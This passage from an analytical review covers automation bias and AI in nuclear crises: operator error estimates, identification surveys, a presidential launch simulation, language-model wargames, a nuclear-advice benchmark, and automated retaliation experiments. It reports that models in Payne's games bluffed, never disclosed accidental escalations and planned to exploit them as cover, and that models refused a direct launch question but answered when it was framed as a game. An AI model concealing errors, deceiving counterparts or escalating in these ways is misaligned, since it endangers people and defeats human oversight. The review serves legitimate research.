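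Let b be the chance that the operator gives up a correct identification for the machine's wrong one (automation bias), and a the chance that the operator sticks to a wrong identification against the machine's correct one (algorithm aversion). Then

wrongful attacks = 49.5 × (0.1 + 0.9b) + 940.5 × 0.1 × a

The second term applies only if the operator can attack contacts that the machine has cleared. If the operator reviews nothing but alarms, it disappears. The table gives rounded results for both arrangements:

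| How the operator settles disagreements | Operator checks every contact | Operator checks only alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No operator, the machine fires alone | 50 | 50 |
| Always chooses the right answer | 5 | 5 |
| Accepts wrong advice one time in five | 14 | 14 |
| Rejects right advice one time in five | 24 | 5 |
| Makes both mistakes one time in five | 33 | 14 |
| Always follows the machine | 50 | 50 |
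| Never follows the machine | 99 | 5 |

An operator who always follows the machine has no effect on the outcome. But when the operator checks every contact, aversion leads to more attacks on harmless contacts than automation bias at the same rate, because the machine's advice on those contacts is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. An operator who ignores the machine entirely attacks twice as many harmless contacts as the machine would alone.

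Reviewing only alarms removes that danger, but the operator will at first misjudge about one of the 9.5 correct alarms. If aversion keeps the operator from changing that judgement, a real attacker gets through.

The illustrative estimate of 0.05 accidental wars assumed that an operator fires at one false alarm in ten, the same rate as the operator in the table who always chooses the right answer. If automation bias affects the operator one time in five, the operator fires at 28% of false alarms and the estimate rises to 0.14, still well below the 0.5 for a protocol of firing at every alarm.

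The calculation assumes that the operator and the machine make mistakes independently, but an aircraft that has strayed off its route with a broken transponder might fool both. If the operator recognised only half of the contacts that fooled the machine, automation bias one time in five would lead to about 30 wrongful attacks rather than 14.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how people use a machine's identification. In 2022 they surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Australia, China, Russia and five others in Europe and Asia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

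Participants were taught to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit, and were told after each one whether they were right. On average they got 2.65 right, barely better than guessing.

Ten test rounds followed, each with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. The last five were harder. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice:

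- **Source:** an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- **Testing:** the source had "undergone extensive testing and training", or was still being tested and trained.
- **Accuracy:** the advice was right or wrong.

In about one round in nine, no advice came and participants could not change their answer.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, and did so more often when the source was well tested. They were more willing to follow a well-tested human than a well-tested AI, but when the sources were still being tested, they preferred the AI. Participants who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got none right.

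Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. They measured knowledge with an index that combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

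The estimate for the highest scorers rests on few people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached roughly 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The predictions also come from a formula whose curve can change direction only once, although the raw averages rise and fall in a similar way.

Switching is not the same as automation bias, because the advice could be right. The share of switches that corrected a wrong answer is a better sign of judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Switching at random would also achieve 50%, so those with the least background seem to have had little idea when to trust the advice.

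### Cadets who checked better

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analyzed good and bad advice separately, and they counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

When the AI was wrong, the young civilians switched to its answer 18.2% of the time (95% interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets 8.3% of the time (4.4 to 12.1), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the source was a person or a machine, which is roughly how a good checker should behave.

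Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the result but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all American, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become widely known, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Knowledge of AI, the main factor in the 2022 survey, did not predict who accepted wrong advice.

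The cadets' biggest advantage may have been that they recognised aircraft better. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the civilians. If both groups did as well in the test as in practice, the cadets would start with the wrong answer 23% of the time and switch to it because of the AI another 8% of the time. They would then confirm about 15 of the radar's 49.5 false alarms. The civilians would confirm about 33, and most of the difference would come from the two groups' first answers. Better recognition training might therefore prevent more wrongful attacks than warnings about trusting machines.

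The study's figures for algorithm aversion, 45% for civilians and 44% for cadets, are much harder to use because they count everyone who received correct advice from the AI and did not switch, including people whose first answer was already correct. The civilians had 1,592 rounds with AI advice, of which about 800 should have had correct advice, and they kept their first answer in 718. Many of them were already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so the experiment does not show how often people reject good advice.

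### How the aircraft task differs from a real watch

Both surveys offered only two answers, friendly and enemy, but a real operator can also label a contact unknown and wait. Nobody in the surveys had to decide whether to shoot, so the results concern the final identification more than the use of force. The researchers also did not separate the error that matters most for accidental war, labeling a friendly aircraft hostile, from labeling an enemy aircraft friendly.

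The researchers chose at random when the AI would be wrong, so it was as likely to err on clear pictures as on confusing ones, and participants could often have caught its mistakes. A real classifier would probably fail most often on the contacts that people also find confusing.

The advice was also wrong as often as it was right, but militaries would be unlikely to buy a machine that erred half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a system get 99 contacts right may barely look at the hundredth. The surveys also could not measure errors of omission, in which the machine raises no alarm and the person misses a threat.

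Participants faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Real operators have more reason to concentrate, but they also have to work under fear and fatigue, so higher stakes could improve or worsen their performance. Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that experimental wargames predict real behaviour better than surveys because players make a series of decisions and face the consequences.

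### Fifteen minutes as president

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt, puts people under more pressure. It is named after the card that carries the American president's launch codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021.

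*"15 minutes to save the world"* (Borger, 2021) describes playing the president in a simulated nuclear alert. The participant is sitting in the Oval Office when a siren sounds, and an officer leads the way to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, and staff have "high confidence" that they are heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos. The attack would kill two million Americans. A general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides in time. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and a Secret Service officer is talking about evacuation.

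The military aide then lays out three options:

| Option | Targets | Estimated toll in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Limited counterforce | Missile silos, main submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full-scale counterforce | A larger attack on nuclear forces | 10–25 million |
| Widest attack | Also war industries and the Russian leadership | 30–45 million |

All three options are launches, but the participant can refuse them. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning. The aides replied that nobody could be sure, and the adviser, who had arrived by then, recalled a recent report of an attempted attack on the warning network. Borger rejected the three options and ordered a strike only if the first missiles landed and proved the attack real.

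Kütt told Borger in 2021 that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three response options and very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later interview with Weiner, Riles says that two thirds of participants launch, even when they have heard that the alarm might be false. The two accounts may cover different groups, since Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations.

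Many participants seem to have doubted the information and launched anyway. Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more or found something unclear but felt pressure to decide, and that some probably chose an option just to end the experience. She gave no number, but the data archive *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) now holds transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, which other researchers could use to count how many questioned the warning.

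Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders who face an unresolved alarm in a crisis launch half the time. If they launched two thirds of the time, the chance of a mistaken launch in the illustrative crisis with a three-minute deadline would rise from 9.7% to about 13%. The person in the loop would then prevent only about one in three mistaken launches.

That comparison needs care because the simulation ends without revealing whether the missiles were real, so a launch was not necessarily a mistake. The initial warning is also unusually convincing, since the staff report hundreds of missiles with high confidence and doubts come up only later. The researchers would learn more about false alarms by varying the strength of the evidence, for example by having satellites report an attack that radars could not confirm. If participants launched as often on the weaker evidence, their approval would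 be close to automatic.

### Who writes the list of options

Some of the launches may have happened because participants had no explicit option to do nothing. Weiner tested this in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some participants saw only a choice of strikes, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, and most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people never wanted to launch but did not think of refusing.

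Adding a larger strike to a list of options can make people more willing to choose a smaller one. The psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and their colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Some chose no strike when the only alternative was one nuclear strike. When the list offered both a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, many of those people chose the smaller bomb. Marketers call this the decoy effect, because an unattractive option makes another look reasonable.

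These surveys asked untrained people about deliberate nuclear use, and an explicit option to hold back may attract people who want to give a respectable answer. But the researchers see a problem similar to the simulation's list in real procedures, in which officers prepare the strike options in advance. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format.

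The list of options also matters when software drafts it. An AI system that recommends three ways of attacking a contact influences the operator, even if it identified the contact correctly and a person makes the decision. The operator might hold fire if the system also offered a warning shot or a radio call. Rautenbach warns that decision-support tools influence which options people notice as well as which they choose. None of the aircraft experiments tested this, because the AI in them gave only an identification.

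### When commanders set the level of trust

A person's ability to check a machine also depends on the time and orders they are given. Rautenbach reports testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. They said staff sometimes took only 20 seconds to approve a target, checking little more than whether the person was male. Rautenbach notes that their account remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had decided to accept.

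On either account, testing individual operators for automation bias would miss much of the problem. A cadet who is good at spotting wrong advice will not catch many mistakes with 20 seconds per target, or under orders to approve anything above a set score. Kahn and colleagues note that such orders could lead to bad results even if the operator is unbiased, and suggest studying such orders with teams in a laboratory.

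## Nuclear crisis games played by language models, with accidents built in

In the Stanford game, the designers decided when the accident would happen. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulates nuclear crises in which language models lead both sides and accidents happen by chance.

### Twenty-one crises between two nuclear powers

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The study appeared in February 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

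The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and a modern but small army, while State Beta has 347 warheads and far more troops. Each game begins with the two already in a crisis, for example over territory, minerals or the loyalty of allies.

In every turn, each model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's next action, announces an intention and chooses an action. A model can bluff by announcing one action and choosing another. Neither model sees the other's choice until both have chosen.

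The actions form an escalation ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne numbered the rungs from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chooses the higher rung gains territory, and the wider the gap between the two sides' choices, the more it gains. A side that leads by five points wins immediately. Otherwise, the side with more territory wins when the turn limit is reached, which is 40 turns in some scenarios and 12 to 20 in others.

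These rules reward escalation. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but a model loses no points for the people it kills. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which would usually have meant losing territory.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached rung 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or higher. Payne counts all 20 as games with tactical nuclear use. But rungs 850 and 950 are only threats to destroy cities, and Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The number of games with actual nuclear use may therefore be lower than 20.

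### How the accident rule works

An accident can happen only when a model chooses rung 125 (announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons) or higher. Each model rates the risk of miscalculation as part of its forecast, and the chance of an accident is 5%, 10% or 15% depending on whether that risk is rated low, medium or high. An accident moves the action up by one, two or three rungs. The affected model learns that this was unintended, but its opponent sees only the more severe action. Payne intended the rule to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure.

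What an accident does depends on the action it replaces:

| Action the model chose | One rung higher | Two rungs higher | Three rungs higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | Nuclear test | Nuclear threat | Limited nuclear strike |
| Threaten the opponent's forces (350) | Limited nuclear strike | Nuclear attack on a homeland base | Several nuclear strikes |
| Several nuclear strikes (725) | Threat to destroy cities | Final warning | All-out nuclear war |
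| Final warning (950) | All-out nuclear war | Top of the ladder | Top of the ladder |

An accident always turns a threat against the opponent's forces into a nuclear strike. At the highest accident rate, a model that made five such threats would have a 56% chance of carrying out at least one strike it had not chosen. Because the ladder mixes threats with attacks, an accident can also make an action less violent, for example by turning a campaign of several strikes into a threat.

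*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post about the study, objects that the simulated accidents only escalate actions. Real failures can also weaken an action, as when a weapon does not fire or an order does not arrive. The post adds that Payne's totals for each model include the accidents, so the models look more aggressive than their choices were.

The rule also means that no game could show an error starting a war between two countries at peace, because no accident can happen until a model has brought up nuclear weapons. Payne's study is about accidental escalation. Its game leaves out contact and misidentification, uses a lottery to determine when force is used unintentionally, and lets the models decide on counter-escalation and whether to stop.

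### Forty-six accidents and no admission

Accidents happened on 46 turns in 18 of the 21 games. Alpha had 34 and Beta had 12. Payne attributes the difference to Alpha's role as the aggressor, which led it to act at the nuclear level more often. Alpha's larger arsenal and weaker army also gave it reason to do so, and the effects of its role and its forces cannot be separated in this design.

Accidents occurred at about the highest rate in the rule, which is 15%. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games can add at most 42. Accidents therefore affected 15% to 17% of nuclear-level actions. The assessed risk of miscalculation must have been high almost every time. If the models' own ratings set the rate, an accident was more likely when a model rated that risk as high.

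Games contained 13 to 15 nuclear-level actions on average. With a 15% chance of an accident on each action, about 90% of games would have at least one, close to the observed 86%.

The lottery caused the unintended escalation in 86% of games, but some coverage took this figure for a failure of the models' judgement. Intelligibberish's *AI Models Used Nuclear Weapons in 95% of War Simulations* (2026), for example, describes it as "unintended escalation beyond the AI's stated intentions". Payne measured separately how far the models' actions went beyond what they had announced. The gap was at least 50 points on the ladder for 18% of Claude's actions, 24% of Gemini's and 10% of GPT-5.2's.

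No model told its opponent that an accident had been unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. Two of the accidents ended their games, so the models could have explained at most 44. If these 44 were independent, the true rate of admission could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

Some models instead planned to exploit their accidents. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini and GPT-5.2 considered using an accident to seem dangerously unpredictable, a tactic often called the madman theory. The game gave them little reason to admit an accident, because an admission could not undo the action, the opponent could not verify it, and appearing ready to escalate was often an advantage.

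Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude's side, GPT-5.2 described that side as having "a consistent escalation bias". Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances.

The game's design encouraged that interpretation. Each model received a record of the gaps between its opponent's announcements and actions. Large gaps at the nuclear level stayed in the record for ten turns or more, under a heading that called them past deceptions. Since an opponent saw only the action, the record would list a large enough accident as a deception.

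The conclusion was also often reasonable. Above rung 200, Claude's actions exceeded its announcements 60% to 70% of the time. If accidents affected about 15% of those actions, only about one surprise in four was an accident, and an opponent that assumed intent every time would usually have been right. Real hostility was common in these games and errors were rare. Between countries that rarely attack each other, the base rate of real hostility is much lower, so the same assumption would usually be wrong.

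### Two nuclear wars that no model chose

Three games reached the top rung, an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing the final warning in one game and several nuclear strikes (rung 725) in the other. The accident from rung 725 needed the longest of the three possible jumps. If all three lengths are equally likely, the chance of such an accident from that rung is at most 5%.

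In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the study, Payne writes that all-out strikes happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". The study is less consistent. It explains the two accidents at length, but elsewhere it includes GPT among the models that "proved willing to reach 1000", and some footnotes record the accidents as choices.

The game that ended after several strikes shows how an accident can mislead an observer. GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns. On turn 19 it announced and chose rung 725, but the lottery moved the action to 1,000. Payne presents this as an example of a model exploiting its reputation for restraint, although the model had chosen the rung it announced. If a researcher with the full data can describe an accident as a ruse, a government that sees only the explosion is likely to make the same mistake.

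Payne reports no games with the accident rule switched off, so the study cannot show how much accidents added to the risk. Without accidents, all-out war might have happened in only one game. But the two games that accidents ended would have continued, with GPT-5.2 already near the top of the escalation ladder.

The comparison would not have cost much to run. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a hostile blog post, estimates from published prices that the whole tournament cost $26 to $29. That may be too low because it counts only the models' visible output, but even ten times that amount would be cheap for a wargame.

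A researcher could also use the existing data, since Payne recorded 90 items for every turn and has published the results. Because a lottery decided which actions became accidents, comparing how opponents responded to accidental and deliberate actions on the same rung would show whether accidents provoke more retaliation, for example because they depart from the pattern the opponent expected. With 46 accidents, though, the comparison could detect only a large difference. Opponents backed down after about a quarter of all nuclear-level actions, and the share after accidents would have to be around 20 percentage points higher or lower to be detectable with reasonable confidence.

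### The same models under different rules

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more between scenarios than the models differed from one another. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models, and its average action was at rung 78, roughly a full conventional assault. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its average action rose to rung 200. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

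The deadline may not be the whole explanation. Payne acknowledges that the games with a deadline also had different stories, some of which pushed towards nuclear war. In one, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched a nuclear strike may have been following its briefing.

Earlier games also gave mixed results. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, all now obsolete, in charge of invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five showed statistically significant initial escalation, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalating ones. Rivera and colleagues' brief for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI,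 describes the escalation as difficult to predict.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar escalation in their own games, in which the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. But nuclear weapons were used only after one side, Red, was ordered to settle the border dispute on its own terms. Before that, both sides set their own goals and went no further than testing nuclear weapons as a show of force. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, neither side even held a test.

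They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the form of the moves. They say they do not know which difference mattered. But giving Red a goal led to war and giving it more weapons did not, so the difference in goals is the more likely explanation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of an extended game. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 expert-written scenarios. In half of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis can do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers also varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

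In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The benchmark's figure is a share of answers, while Payne's 95% is a share of games, so the two are not directly comparable. An average game in Payne's study contained about 31 actions. If each had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one. According to the critical forum post, actions at rung 450 or above made up at most 11% of any model's choices. At a rate of 11%, 97% of average-length games would include one. The models in Payne's games did choose nuclear strikes more often than those in the benchmark, but the difference is smaller than the 95%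 figure suggests. A real crisis also involves many decisions, so the benchmark's low rate per answer offers only limited reassurance.

### How often the same question gets the same answer

Jensen and colleagues found that a model often gave different advice when they repeated a question word for word, changing only the order of the options. The table covers the crisis scenarios:

| Model | All five answers agreed | Some answers nuclear, others not |
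|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

When DeepSeek's model recommended nuclear use, asking it the same question again would often have produced a different recommendation. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. A lower setting would make them more repeatable but not better. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and recommended nuclear use most often.

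The country a model advised affected its answers more than the pressure described in the scenario. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five. Jensen and colleagues point out that the differences between countries may be appropriate, since some states do threaten early nuclear use and China has promised not to strike first.

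For studying accidents, the benchmark's biggest gap is that its options include neither a private message to the other side nor a request for more information. A government that suspects an error would want to ask the other side what had happened. In the main test, a model that preferred to investigate before acting would have had to choose something else. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed across the benchmark were close to an existing option, often combined with another or with a condition attached.

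The language and framing of a question can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models an identical history of a crisis between two invented countries and asked for a decision in the tenth round. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine answered when the question was posed as a move in an academic game. The games may therefore produce advice that the same model would not give an official who asked directly, though an official could just as easily describe a real crisis as a game.

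Other simulations with language models produced more limited wars. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes repeated simulations of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider one in 2035. Nuclear weapons usually came into use when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at stake. The strikes were generally few and aimed at military targets, and stalemate was the most common result.

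Keay says that exercises with human players and political-military analysis led him to similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had already supplied the model with wargame findings and military doctrine and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. The model could have been repeating the experts' views. Keay gives no figures for how often each outcome occurred.

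### Why the models escalate

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), by two specialists in nuclear wargaming, offers one of three competing explanations for the escalation and points to the models' training texts. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less exists on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. The Decoder similarly quotes Schneider as saying that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation".

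Payne puts more weight on a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer. This could explain why GPT-5.2 avoided escalation until a deadline made defeat certain, but he says he cannot prove it without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. League and Dawson suspect the models' behaviour comes from the goals designers write into the games.

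The existing results count against any explanation that relies on training texts alone. Most of the eight models in the benchmark probably learned from much the same strategic literature, but one recommended nuclear threats or use almost three times as often as another. GPT-5.2 had the same training in all of Payne's games, yet its behaviour changed completely between scenarios. The texts could still matter, since a model's goal may decide which of their arguments it uses.

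The models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. League and Dawson mention a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The leaders in Payne's games are a young, Harvard-educated president and a dramatic premier of humble origins, which may have prompted the models to draw on accounts of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same leaders, and that none followed the careful crisis management of the real Cold War. This rules out simple copying of events, but the models may still have used Cold War arguments.

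### What the games say about people

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between language models as wargames, because wargames are for studying human judgement and these games produce data only about models. They would rather use the software to write scenarios, answer players' questions and analyse transcripts, while people make the decisions. Keay likewise thinks Payne's results offer limited insight into how a real war would escalate.

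Payne agrees that such games are mainly about the models. He supports using them because software can play thousands of crises when history provides only a few, and because armed forces already use AI in ways that may affect how leaders see a crisis. He argues that models could also help researchers study human strategy, if the researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they do not.

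His own study did not establish this because, unlike in the Stanford game, no people played the same scenarios. League and Dawson warn that extra repetitions cannot solve the problem. Running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely, including its biases, but researchers need something outside the model to detect those biases.

League and Dawson also reject the view that only human decisions are worth studying, since people and AI systems may make future decisions together. By that reasoning, the most useful experiment about accidents would give human players an AI adviser, let an accident happen, and measure whether the advice changed their response. Payne's models did not disclose any of the accidents, and an adviser that recommended the same silence could prevent a telephone call that might end a crisis.

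A simpler first experiment could build on League and Dawson's proposal to run one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying whether it chooses from a menu and whether the designers set its goals. Researchers could vary the accident rule in the same runs. If half of 300 games had accidents, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 50% to 66%. It would be the first direct measurement of how much accidents add to escalation in a game of this kind, though only for the model tested.

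## Survey experiments on threats of automated nuclear retaliation

The studies described so far mostly treat automation as a danger, but it may also prevent wars. If a country's leaders cannot call off its retaliation, an enemy has less reason to attack in the hope that they will hold back. Two political scientists have tested part of this argument on British members of parliament (MPs).

Leaders have little reason to carry out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power, because doing so would invite a devastating reply. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

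Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together, neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in for fear of a slip. An automated launch system combines the two ideas, because its owner cannot easily back down and it might fire by mistake.

Suppose a country would gain 1 point by crossing an opponent's red line and lose 20 in a nuclear strike. Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of a strike is below 5%. If the country thinks a human leader would carry out the threat 2% of the time and a machine 90% of the time, automating the threat would deter it from crossing.

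### What Dead Hand automates

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, because it feared that American missiles could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. The system entered service in 1985. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

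By this account, a person makes the final decision, but former Soviet officials disagreed about this in 1992 and 1993. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the system would launch all the missiles automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said the military had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's own advice. More recent accounts, including Podvig's, favour the version in which a person decides. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation.

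Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, said that the system also protected against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the leadership died. Used this way, partial automation would replace launch on warning and make a mistaken launch less likely.

Some Americans want a similar system. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", arguing that new weapons leave too little time to respond. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) criticised the idea because of the risk of automation bias.

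### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and the threatened country more willing to back down. They ran three experiments, two with samples of the British public and one with MPs.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, which Britain is bound to help defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. The experiments compared two versions of this threat:

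- **Human control:** Putin has given the order to the Russian military, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm it.
- **Automation:** Russia's AI systems will launch a weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

In the first experiment, participants also read that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped these sentences from the other two experiments because they might exaggerate the difference. Participants in the public samples saw one of the two versions, while every MP saw both in random order.

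The table gives the effect of automation compared with human control:

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to back down | Significantly higher | No significant change | Significantly higher |
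| Perceived chance of a mistaken strike if NATO does not cross the line | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat of retaliation was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Among the 117 MPs, support for crossing it was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly 10 MPs.

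Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. Participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study. In the first experiment, 35% thought a nuclear strike was more likely than not if NATO defied the vague warning. After an explicit threat, 56% thought so, and support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%.

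### Did the machine make the threat more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to work by making a strike seem more likely. The MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not think a strike was more likely, so this commitment argument does not explain the result for the group closest to real decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters.

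Another difficulty is that people have a reason to back down only if doing so makes them safer, and a machine that fires by mistake endangers them even if they obey. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken strike about as much as it raised the perceived chance of a strike after defiance. Taken at face value, these answers mean that obeying Putin reduced the perceived danger no more with the machine than without it. For MPs, obeying reduced the perceived risk by about 11 points with automation and 12 without. Fear of the machine may therefore have influenced people more than any calculation about its threat.

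The scenario also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed, so they had no reason to suspect a bluff. A real government would have to judge whether the system existed, and the effect would probably be smaller if it had doubts.

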